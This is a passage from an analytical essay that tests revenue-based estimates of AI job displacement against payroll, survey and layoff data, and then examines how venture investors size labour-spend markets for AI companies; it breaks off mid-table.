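| amkhal's low inputs | $69 billion | 20% | 3 | $60,000 | 690,000 |
| Low inputs with the higher wage | $69 billion | 20% | 3 | $100,000 | 414,000 |
| Central case, October 2026 | $151 billion | 40% | 12 | $100,000 | 7.2 million |
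| Low share and multiplier, October 2026 | $151 billion | 20% | 3 | $100,000 | 906,000 |
| Lowest defensible inputs, October 2026 | $151 billion | 10% | 2 | $100,000 | 302,000 |
| Highest defensible inputs, October 2026 | $151 billion | 75% | 20 | $100,000 | 22.7 million |

Five months of very fast revenue growth roughly doubled the answer. The choice of share and multiplier changes it 75-fold.

The share and the multiplier affect the result only through their product, which is the labour replaced per dollar of total AI revenue. This is $4.80 in the central case and ranges from $0.20 to $15 in the table.

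### From freelancers to all workers

Applying a ratio from the freelance market to every dollar of AI revenue is the weakest step in the calculation. Freelancers are unusually easy to drop, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that freelance platforms cover only a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work done in teams.

Even if AI caused the entire fall in the freelance share in Stevens's sample, dividing that fall by the rise in the AI share gives only about $0.18 of freelance work replaced per AI dollar. At that rate, $69 billion would amount to about 126,000 job-equivalents. To reach $4.80, firms must also have replaced $4.62 of work by employees, agencies and other suppliers per AI dollar, and Stevens measured none of that work.

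One defence of the formula is that replacing employees may save more than replacing freelancers, because employers also pay for employees' benefits, equipment and office space. Employers may take longer to do it. But the central case estimates what AI spending has already replaced, so replacement that happens later doesn't support it.

The hiring that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy AI buyers is weaker evidence against the formula than it seems. These firms spend about $400 per employee a year on AI. If each dollar replaced $4.80 of labor, a firm of 27 people would lose half a job, which ordinary growth could easily hide.

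Software companies are a harder test of the $4.80 ratio because some already spend heavily on AI. Goldman Sachs found that this spending equals about 10% of engineering labour costs at some companies, according to Tech Brew (2026). If each dollar spent on AI did $4.80 worth of work, AI at a company with 100 engineers would do the work of another 48. The company should then produce about 50% more, or employ about a third fewer engineers than it otherwise would. Chen and Stratton found that extra time spent on review absorbed part of the gains from coding agents, which makes such a large effect doubtful.

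Tech Brew adds that AI spending at these companies could soon match what they pay people. At the same ratio, AI would then do the work of 480 engineers alongside the 100 human engineers. The ratio will probably fall as spending grows, because firms first give AI the work that is easiest and most profitable to hand over. If it does, doubling AI revenue would less than double displacement.

### Worldwide revenue and US jobs

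The 3.3 million is meant to cover only the United States, although Anthropic and OpenAI sell worldwide. Later in the essay, amkhal puts 30 to 40% of the displacement abroad, mostly in countries that do outsourced office work, such as India and the Philippines. Subtracting 35% leaves about 2.2 million job-equivalents in the United States.

The formula could still be right worldwide, because the location of the losses doesn't change the amount of labour cost replaced. But a US salary is the wrong divisor for jobs lost abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $38 billion from exports in 2024 with 1.82 million workers, or about $21,000 per worker, and wages are only part of that. If 35% of the $331 billion is replaced abroad, that is $116 billion, or 5.5 million workers at $21,000 each. That is three times as many as the whole Philippine industry employed, and it was still adding jobs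 that year. Indian technology workers bring in about $49,000 each, but even at that rate the figure would be 2.4 million. Either less of the displacement is abroad than amkhal thinks, or $331 billion is too high.

### Work that nobody was paid for before

SemiAnalysis sees anecdotal signs that a large part of token spending pays for new work. If the cost of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, a firm that rarely bought one may do so before every project.

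Suppose a customer runs 1,000 AI reviews at $2 each and would have paid a researcher $2,000 for only one of them. The AI supplier earns $2,000, and the researcher loses $2,000 of work. The multiplier on the replaced review is 1,000, but the substitution share is only 0.1%, so each dollar of AI revenue replaces $1 of labour. Because a high multiplier can easily occur with a low share, both should be estimated from the same spending. The central case instead combines a multiplier from firms that dropped freelancers with a share from millions of unrelated conversations.

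In the central case, the formula allows for new work by treating 60% of revenue as replacing no workers. But that 60% comes from the same usage labels, which do not distinguish new work from existing work.

### Cheaper work and extra demand

When AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it, which can restore some of the lost work. Suppose a tax return takes $100 of labour and AI takes over 40% of the hours. With a multiplier of 12, meaning that $1 of AI replaces $12 of labour, the AI costs $3.33 and the cost of a return falls to $63.33. If the price falls by the same proportion, sales have to rise by 67% to bring back all the hours. Demand would have to grow by about 1.1% for each 1% fall in price.

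With a multiplier of 2, the AI costs $20 and the price falls only to $80. To offset the job loss, demand would have to grow by about 2.3% for each 1% fall in price. A high multiplier therefore means more displacement per AI dollar but also makes the loss easier to offset. If the seller faces little competition and keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't fall and this offset disappears.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argues from the history of spreadsheets in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. After they arrived, the United States lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. These totals don't show whether the bookkeepers themselves found better jobs.

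More recently, researchers writing in ProMarket used records covering more than 95% of US employers and found that industries more exposed to generative AI gained output, jobs and wages between 2017 and 2024. The gains began well before ChatGPT, so something else may have caused much of the growth. Workers received only about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output that the researchers attribute to AI.

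In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that AI-related freelance job postings had budgets about 52% higher than other postings in the same category and month. Larger projects could replace some of the small tasks that clients no longer buy, but the budgets alone don't show whether total spending on freelancers rose.

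*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, models the next twenty years. Even when they cut the cost of adopting AI by 90% and raised exposure ninefold, unemployment stayed below 6.5% in the long run, partly because workers retrained. The result depends on their estimate that AI and labour strongly complement each other, and this could change as AI systems become more capable.

This means 7.2 million shouldn't be treated as the number of jobs the economy has lost, though the formula may still be a valid measure of gross displacement.

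### Falling prices

If AI replaces $1.2 million of labour for $100,000 and the supplier then halves its price, revenue falls to $50,000. With the multiplier still at 12, the formula would give only $600,000 of displaced labour. The multiplier should have risen to 24, because the AI still replaces the same amount of labour.

Someone who uses a free chatbot instead of paying a translator displaces work without adding to AI revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year more to US consumers than they paid for it, and that most of the tools were free or nearly free. Most of that value probably has nothing to do with lost jobs, but AI revenue doesn't include whatever part does.

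So far, customers' spending on AI has grown even as tokens became cheaper. Uber, for example, used up its yearly AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, according to Fortune (2026). Falling prices can still distort the estimate, so a forecaster should adjust the multiplier whenever the cost of a finished task changes. The price of a token is a poor substitute for that cost, because an agent may use many more tokens than a chatbot on the same task.

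### Working backwards from a claim about jobs

The formula is more useful for checking a claim about jobs than for making one. With the central inputs, 10 million job-equivalents would require $208 billion of revenue, which amkhal expects by early 2027. With amkhal's low inputs, they would require $1 trillion, which according to the essay delays the 10 million by only a year or two. But in one of amkhal's scenarios, revenue levels off at $500 billion, so with the low inputs the total would never exceed 5 million.

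The fastest scenario passes 100 million job-equivalents by mid-2028. That would be more than 60% of a US workforce of 160 million, so the share and the multiplier could not both stay constant while revenue grew that much.

Estimates of exposed work also limit how much labour AI could plausibly have replaced so far. SemiAnalysis identifies US tasks worth about $1.5 trillion a year in labour that current AI could credibly take over or speed up, and most of its evidence so far is of AI assisting workers. With the highest inputs in the table, AI would already have replaced $2.3 trillion of labour. Even if 35% of that were abroad, AI would have replaced almost all the exposed US work, so we can rule out this combination. The central inputs give $725 billion, of which about $470 billion would be in the United States. That is nearly a third of the exposed work, which is hard to reconcile with evidence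 that AI is mostly assisting workers.

The formula can also show when two forecasts conflict. You and Bye consider a case in which the two companies' revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027. With amkhal's central inputs, that would mean 14.4 million job-equivalents worldwide, or about 9.4 million in the United States if 35% of them were abroad. Goldman Sachs expects about 15 million displaced US workers over ten years. A forecaster who expects that revenue and accepts those inputs would therefore have to expect most of Goldman's total within a year. If each dollar of AI revenue displaced $0.60 of labour, the same revenue would displace about 1.2 million US job-equivalents, which is easily compatible with Goldman's ten-year forecast.

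## What payroll and labour statistics show so far

If AI had already displaced workers on the scale that some readings of its revenue imply, payroll records and government surveys should show some trace of it. They show one fairly clear change, a fall in the hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI, and little else. How to interpret this depends on what else could have caused the fall and how large an effect the data could have detected.

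### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

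Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if their employment had kept pace with the other groups. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations.

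Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young workers. Departures don't explain it, because young people in highly exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022, and this drop was no smaller than the one for young people in the least exposed jobs. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and has not appeared in the same way where they use it mainly as an assistant.

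People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Their employment in those groups has fallen short of the other groups' path by 21% of its starting level. Multiplying these three figures gives a rough upper limit on the number of missing jobs, equal to 1.2% of all workers, or 1.9 million in a workforce of 160 million. Most of the people who would have held those jobs probably work elsewhere, since the less exposed occupations took on more young workers over the same period.

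The true national figure is probably much lower, because ADP's clients are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2% in the ADP data but only 2.2% in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. Applying the same ratio to the 1.9 million would reduce it to about 320,000.

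The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, 23% in one and 21% in the other. They differ most on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 change in how it weights the survey answers. Without weighting, the survey's gap is 4.7%.

### AI, interest rates or something else

Four other explanations compete with AI for the young workers' gap: interest rates, pandemic over-hiring, remote work and education.

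The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations hurt most by higher rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, so the increases should have narrowed the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth went from 17.9% to 17.8%. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may understate how much the recent increases hurt office work. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

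Over-hiring explains more of the decline, but it doesn't fully fit the timing either. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because lockdowns did less harm to office work. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. If it were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have ended then, but it continued for another 17 points. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference, so a slump in technology hiring doesn't fully explain the decline either.

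Still, the trends had diverged before ChatGPT. A study by Frank and colleagues, which the ADP researchers cite, found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating. Nobody can be sure what would have happened without AI.

Firms may find it harder to train beginners who work from home, but adjusting for remote work lowers the estimate only to 15.2%. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that adjusting for remote work removes much more of the link with AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that recent graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people can do an occupation's work remotely.

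Adjusting for education makes the most difference. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the adjustment cuts the estimate to 9.1%, which is only borderline statistically significant. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together cuts it to 8.0%, which isn't significant. If the pandemic damaged students' education, these lower figures are closer to AI's real effect. But AI is particularly good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

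The newest data therefore favour lasting causes, including AI, over interest rates and the end of the hiring boom. They support the view that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some white-collar occupations, though this effect is perhaps half as large as the headline gap or less. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That judgement is still fair for claims about how much of the gap AI caused, but the case for a temporary disturbance has weakened.

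The gap still has not produced a significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found this even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which added nearly two percentage points to the measured rate.

### Results for whole occupations and whole countries

The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains the Lab's reasoning that automation at scale would shrink the occupations at greatest risk. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

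The European Central Bank reached a different conclusion about the US. *AI and the US labour market* (Pommer, 2026) divided occupations into three groups by the risk that AI would substitute for workers. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4% on average in high-risk occupations, such as economists and graphic designers, and rose by 13% in low-risk ones, such as electricians and high school teachers. With other factors held equal, the gap in employment growth was about 15 percentage points.

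Pommer attributes a widening of the gap to AI, but this is hard to accept because three of the six years covered came before ChatGPT and included the pandemic. The total shift was also modest, with high-risk jobs falling from 35% to 33% of US employment, according to *AI boom’s US employment, wage impact muted so far, ECB study finds*.

If AI removed a million jobs from high-risk occupations, their share of a 160-million workforce would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. The occupational mix shifted three times as much in six years from all causes combined, which helps explain how Yale could find no effect from AI.

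Danish researchers can link AI use to wage records for individual workers, which no US study has done on a national scale. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and matched their answers to those records. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

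Newer Danish data are less reassuring. The employment shortfall that Bonin and colleagues found at early AI adopters grew from 6% after two years to 11% by late 2025. Hiring at these firms was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in the rest. A study that ended in 2024 would have missed most of this. But early adopters account for only about a quarter of the jobs lost in AI-exposed Danish industries, so most of the decline has some other cause, or at least doesn't come directly from these firms.

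### Why losses partly cancel within firms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues used US résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to study why jobs often remain when AI takes over some of their tasks. They identified the employees who built AI applications at each firm, worked out what those applications did, and matched the applications to other employees' tasks.

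The result depends on how AI's reach is spread across a job. Software that files expense reports takes over one task, and the employee can spend the time on other work. A customer-service chatbot affects most of what an agent does, so the agent has little else to turn to. Hampole and colleagues measured both features:

- When the average exposure of an occupation's tasks was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years.
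- When that exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, again by one standard deviation, the share rose by about 7.5%.

Firms that adopted AI grew faster and hired more people. Within firms, employment in the well-paid, highly exposed occupations fell by only about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. The growth of the adopting firms more than offset this decline, so those occupations slightly increased their share of total employment. Business, finance and engineering still lost nearly 2% of their employment share in five years. Food service workers' share also fell, although AI did hardly any of their tasks, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

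Growing firms tend to buy more AI, so Hampole and colleagues needed a way to separate AI's effect from that of growth. They relied on firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. When a university began producing more AI specialists, its usual employers could adopt AI more cheaply, regardless of their growth prospects.

The data mostly predate generative AI, which covers more of the tasks in a typical office job than earlier systems did, so replacement could now be more common relative to reallocation. Spending $1 million on a product that handles most of one job is a stronger sign of displacement than spending the same amount on a product that handles a single task in many jobs.

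### Whether millions of lost jobs are hidden

amkhal argues that the losses have gone into places where the unemployment rate doesn't count them. The table breaks down the 2.4 million US job-equivalents in that estimate and adds the losses abroad.

| Hiding place | Statistic | AI's part, in amkhal's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hires | Average monthly job growth fell from 166,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025 | 1 to 2 million jobs, of which the total includes 1 million |
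| Flat wages | Labour's share of US GDP has fallen by 0.8 percentage points since 2023 | $120 billion a year, or 1.2 million job-equivalents |
| Worse first jobs | Among graduates in jobs that need no degree, the share earning over $45,000 fell from 47% in 2009 to 34% | 100,000 to 300,000 job-equivalents |
| Offshore contracts | Outsourcing employs about 7.6 million people in India and the Philippines | 1 to 2 million job-equivalents, on top of the US total |

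**Missing hires** are the strongest part of the case, but the estimate that AI accounts for 1 to 2 million of them doesn't fit amkhal's own explanation. Employers added about 1.8 million fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024. The estimate would make AI responsible for more than half of that slowdown, yet amkhal thinks most of it is a correction of pandemic over-hiring. Growth in the supply of workers must also have slowed, because otherwise unemployment would have risen sharply while employers added 15,000 jobs a month.

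A better estimate looks only at white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the 2005 to 2019 trend. The shortfall is sensitive to that trend, and would disappear if the trend growth rate had been about 0.7 percentage points a year lower since 2019 for any reason.

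Some of the report's evidence doesn't rely on a trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged. The researchers caution that interest rates and over-hiring may have contributed to these declines. Together with the payroll evidence, these figures make several hundred thousand missing hires plausible. For there to be a million, AI would have to account for two thirds of the white-collar shortfall, and none of these studies shows that.

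Flat wages are much weaker evidence. amkhal assumes, without citing a source, that AI caused half of the fall in labour's share of GDP. The estimate depends on that assumption, because each tenth of a percentage point of GDP attributed to AI is worth $30 billion, or 300,000 job-equivalents. Labour's share can also fall because profits rise, even if no worker is paid less.

Direct evidence on pay is mixed. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a theory from Torsten Slok of Apollo that AI is holding down wages without reducing the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok's finding that wages grew more slowly in occupations with heavy AI use fits this theory, but the ECB and Danish studies found no effect on wages. In the ADP data, pay has grown somewhat more slowly for people who stayed in exposed jobs, but the difference is small and the records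 exclude bonuses and shares. Even if AI is holding down pay, a displacement forecast shouldn't count that as lost jobs.

**Worse first jobs** mostly reflect the same losses as missing hires. If a graduate works in a café because a bank never advertised an analyst's job, that is one missing hire, but amkhal's total can count that person twice. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree was 41.5% in early 2026, near the bottom of its usual range of 40 to 50%. Those jobs do seem to have got worse, mostly since 2023, so AI may have lowered some graduates' earnings, but little of that decline should be counted as additional lost jobs.

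AI could be displacing offshore contract workers, whose job losses would not appear in US statistics but should appear in Indian and Philippine ones. If it had displaced 1 to 2 million of them, the two countries' industries would employ 13 to 26% more people without that displacement. India's technology workforce still grew by 2.3% in the 2026 financial year, but the consultancy EY estimated that automation had reduced its entry-level jobs by 20 to 25%.

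Work is also moving from the United States to India. Outsource Accelerator, an outsourcing trade site, cites a survey of 2,392 professionals in the two countries on the workplace app Blind, in which 38% reported that their employer was replacing US jobs with Indian ones. The app's users aren't a representative sample, but such transfers would make AI appear responsible for job losses in the United States and hide some of its effect on jobs in India.

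The claim of hidden displacement is therefore partly right. AI could have reduced US employment by several hundred thousand jobs without raising unemployment, mainly because employers didn't open vacancies they otherwise would have. An estimate reaches millions only if it counts lower pay as lost jobs or counts the same person twice.

### Call centres as a test case

Customer service is one of the few fields where a forecaster can compare sales of AI products with a count of jobs. Many companies sell software that answers customers. Hampole and colleagues' results predict the largest job losses where AI covers most of a worker's tasks, as chatbots do for customer service agents.

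Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide had fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. In the United States, employment has fallen among young customer service representatives but held steady or grown among older ones, according to SIEPR.

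Employment at outsourcing firms in the Philippines is still growing, but more slowly. According to the industry association, these firms, many of them call centres, added about 135,000 workers in 2024, bringing the total to 1.82 million, and about 60,000 in 2025. They would have to add roughly 200,000 a year to reach the 2.5 million workers projected for 2028.

Salesforce takes in $800 million a year from Agentforce, its AI agents used largely for customer service. That would pay for 38,000 Philippine outsourcing workers at about $21,000 each. If each dollar spent on Agentforce replaced $3.30 of outsourced work, the lower of the ratios from Ramp's freelance study, it would replace the work of about 126,000 people. In the Philippines alone, 5.3% of the industry's workforce is 96,000 people, and the worldwide fall must be several times that.

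One supplier's sales could therefore account for a noticeable part of the decline, and other suppliers sell similar products. AI is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one, because employment peaked when OpenAI's annual sales were still around $1 billion, and few companies could have replaced their agents by then.

The speed of the job losses is more informative for a forecast. This very exposed occupation lost about 5% of its jobs while AI revenue multiplied many times over.

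### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which collects employers' announcements, counted 17,375 US job cuts blamed on AI in the first nine months of 2025. Employers blamed economic conditions for 208,227 and cuts in federal spending for 293,753, according to *AI isn't really moving the job market compared to bigger economic factors*.

Workers give a very different answer. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% reported losing a job to AI since 2023, which would be 4.8 million people in a workforce of 160 million.

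US employers laid off about 1.6 million people a month between January 2023 and July 2026, or roughly 69 million in total. The survey implies that AI caused 7% of these layoffs, while the employers' announcements imply about 0.1%.

Layoff announcements miss most of the job losses AI might cause. They cover large public cuts for which the employer gives a reason, but leave out small firms, freelancers whose contracts end, and vacancies that nobody fills. Employers also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in their cuts, which critics call "AI washing", because investors prefer a company that is automating to one that is losing customers. Amazon had cut more than 30,000 jobs by early 2026, during a large push into AI, but said the aim was to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*. An outsider can't tell how many of those jobs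 AI replaced, how many Amazon cut to pay for data centres, and how many it would have cut anyway.

The survey has the opposite weakness. Its 3% figure represents only about 38 people, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 4%. Some respondents may blame AI for jobs they lost to a reorganisation, and a few careless answers can easily double the estimate of something so rare. Respondents also reported gains more often than losses. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion.

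Unemployment insurance claims don't depend on anyone's explanation. A study of California's claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. This finding is worth watching because the ADP data show a problem only with hiring.

### The layoff wave that did not arrive

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an assessment based on 18 months of the company's research. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, he wrote that he did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was about one job opening for each unemployed person. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers.

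McCrory attributes this to AI's uneven abilities. There is no occupation in which Claude handles every task, and people who know a field well get better results from it and recover better from its mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by the summer of 2027.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of McCrory's employer, has been less consistent. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did nine-tenths of a job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining tenth. A month later he was again warning of lasting job losses. The company was about to sell shares and had reasons to reassure the public, but McCrory's figures on total unemployment and job openings come from the government and agree with outside studies.

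Lichtenberg reports that by November, new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to a four-week average of 195,000 a week, the lowest in the history of the series according to Goldman Sachs. Employers laid off 1% of their workers in September. Goldman's economists now think the wave of AI-driven layoffs feared at the start of the year has been delayed.

Record-low unemployment claims are strong evidence against a forecast of mass layoffs in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about displacement in general, because someone who has never been hired can't normally claim unemployment benefits. Hires in September equalled only 3.4% of total employment, so claims could stay at a record low while young people find it increasingly hard to start a career.

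### How small an effect the data could detect

A study that finds no effect shows only that any effect was too small for its data to detect. Researchers usually treat an estimate as significant when it is about twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance error. For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error.

Even with millions of records, ADP's data give an imprecise estimate of job displacement, because the comparison is between about 650 occupations, whose employment changes for many reasons. For workers over 35, the standard error of the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 3 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would need a gap of about 6% to call it significant and 8.4% to detect it reliably. If the most exposed fifth of occupations employs a fifth of the workforce,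 or 32 million people, a gap of 8.4% is 2.7 million jobs. The smallest gap they could reliably detect may be somewhat lower with all ages combined, but adding workers helps only a little because most of the noise comes from the occupations.

Other data have lower limits:

| Data | Smallest effect likely to stand out | In a workforce of 160 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with the unexposed | About 1 percentage point | 400,000 unemployed people |
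| Total payroll employment | About 0.6%, the size of the preliminary 2025 revision | 900,000 jobs |
| Monthly layoff rate | 0.1 percentage points, the smallest change in the published rate | 160,000 layoffs a month |
| Employment of older workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About 8% | 2.7 million jobs |

The unemployment limit comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's study for Anthropic and covers only people who are still looking for work. The payroll limit comes from the government's announcement in September 2025 that employers had 911,000 fewer jobs that March than it had estimated. An AI effect smaller than that could be hidden by such revisions, and even a larger one would be hard to separate from the effects of interest rates or immigration.

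AI could therefore have reduced total US employment by up to about 900,000 jobs without any of these sources showing it clearly. That is more than the low estimates from AI revenue, which start at about 300,000 job-equivalents worldwide, so payroll data can't rule those out. The central estimate for October 2026 implies a loss of 4 or 5 million jobs in the United States, about 3% of the total. The data would almost certainly show a loss that large unless new jobs had replaced most of those lost to AI.

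Given the same limit, a net loss of 1.5 million jobs a year from AI should show up in total employment within about seven months, plus the wait for revised figures. A net loss of 200,000 a year would take more than four years to show up.

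## How early-stage investment models should treat labour effects

An investor in a young AI company has to decide before payroll data can show how many jobs AI displaces. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young private companies, usually last about ten years, so the investor has to guess now what customers will pay for AI near the end of that time. If customers will pay out of the wages they save, the guess about revenue is also a guess about displaced work.

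### How investors value a young company

A simple valuation needs the size of the market, the company's share of it, its profit margin, the years until investors can sell their shares (the exit), and the chance that the company fails first. In *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-up Firms*, Aswath Damodaran of New York University uses the Indian food delivery company Zomato as an example. He expected Indians to order $25 billion of food online a year within a decade, 40% of it through Zomato. Zomato keeps about 22% of each order, so its revenue from that $10 billion of food would be $2.2 billion. A 35% margin would leave about $770 million of operating profit.

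Investors can easily forget the 22% when they use wages to measure a market. An occupation's wage bill, like the value of the food, is the money that changes hands now, and a new company in the middle keeps only part of it.

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists and found that 20% of firms don't forecast a company's cash flows, rising to 31% of firms that invest only at an early stage. About half set the price crudely, by dividing the amount they want to invest by the stake they want to own, so an investor who wants 20% of a company for $5 million values it at $25 million. Existing forecasts are poor, since the firms reported that only 28% of their companies met projections.

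### The claim that AI can sell into wage budgets

Many venture investors think AI companies can earn far more than software companies did, because they can sell finished work instead of tools. In Sequoia Capital's *Services*, Julien Bek imagines a company that pays $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for an accountant to close its books. A software maker could compete only for the $10,000, but Bek thinks a company whose AI closes the books can also compete for the $120,000. He defines that company's addressable market as "all labour spend in a category".

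He advises founders to start with work that customers already outsource. Those customers have a budget for it and can change supplier without reorganising their own staff. The advice fits the Ramp data, in which firms that relied on freelancers cut spending on them. It also means that the part of the wage bill an AI company can reach soon is much smaller than the whole.

Other investors make the same case with larger numbers. Andreessen Horowitz compares a business software market of $300 billion a year with many trillions in white-collar pay. Madrona's *Service as Software* compares $900 billion with tens of trillions, and Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* puts the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. All three firms invest in the kind of companies they describe. The first two firms' estimates of the software market differ threefold, even though that market is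 easier to measure than the pay.

The ratio of wages to software spending also varies by department. In customer support, where many people expect AI to replace workers early, the ratio is about four to one, based on figures cited by the investor Tunguz (60–70% of costs for labour and 15–20% for software). Tunguz advises sellers to win some of the software budget first and go after wages later.

The largest claim comes from SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI and told prospective shareholders that business applications of AI were a $22.7 trillion market (Fortune, 2026). If AI companies charged 15% of the labour cost they replaced, they would have to replace $151 trillion of labour to earn that much, which is more than the world's yearly output. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (NYU Stern, 2026), Damodaran calls a similar figure from SpaceX's bankers "more hallucination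 than estimate".

These totals measure what employers pay people. They don't show whether employers will move that money to AI suppliers, and buyers' own accounts only partly support that claim. Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) surveyed 100 senior technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees about how they fund AI. Only 9% took the money entirely from headcount budgets, while 20% took it entirely from software budgets and 21% used entirely new money. Another 46% combined new money with money from existing budgets, and some of that may have come from wages. Technology leaders mostly control software budgets, so a survey of heads of customer service might find a higher share taking the money from headcount.

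In 2025, actual spending on AI was still small compared with the wage-based markets. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in their Menlo Ventures report *2025*, estimated spending on legal AI at $650 million. Bek values transactional legal work, such as drafting contracts, at $20–25 billion, so legal AI spending was at most about 3% of that, as some of it may have gone on other legal work. Customers were also still buying tools. Of the $8.4 billion they spent on general-purpose AI applications, $7.2 billion went on assistants and only $750 million on platforms for agents. But spending on industry-specific AI nearly tripled that year, so both comparisons will have changed since.

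### A market estimate in five steps

Some investors are more careful. F-Prime Capital's *How much labor spend will AI capture?* starts from the budget of a customer support department. About 40% of it pays for managers, technology and other fixed costs, and the other 60% pays the people who answer customers. AI might handle 50 to 75% of their work. AI suppliers often charge about $1 per conversation, which is 10 to 20% of the $5 to $10 it costs when a person handles it.

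F-Prime concludes that AI companies can reach 10–20% of labour spending. Its own figures multiply to only 3–9% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 at the low end, 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.2 at the high end). They also leave out two things an investor needs, which are how many customers will have switched by the exit and how much of the market one company will win. With those added, the estimate is:

*company revenue = wage bill × automatable share × adoption by the exit year × price as a share of savings × company's share*

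"Savings" here means the labour cost that AI replaces, before subtracting what the customer pays for the AI. The example below uses invented numbers for an occupation with a wage bill of $100 billion.

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | – | $100 billion |
| Work that AI can do well enough and cheaply enough | 40% | $40 billion |
| Part of that work that customers have handed to AI by the exit year | 30% | $12 billion |
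| Price of the AI, as a share of the labour cost it replaces | 15% | $1.8 billion |
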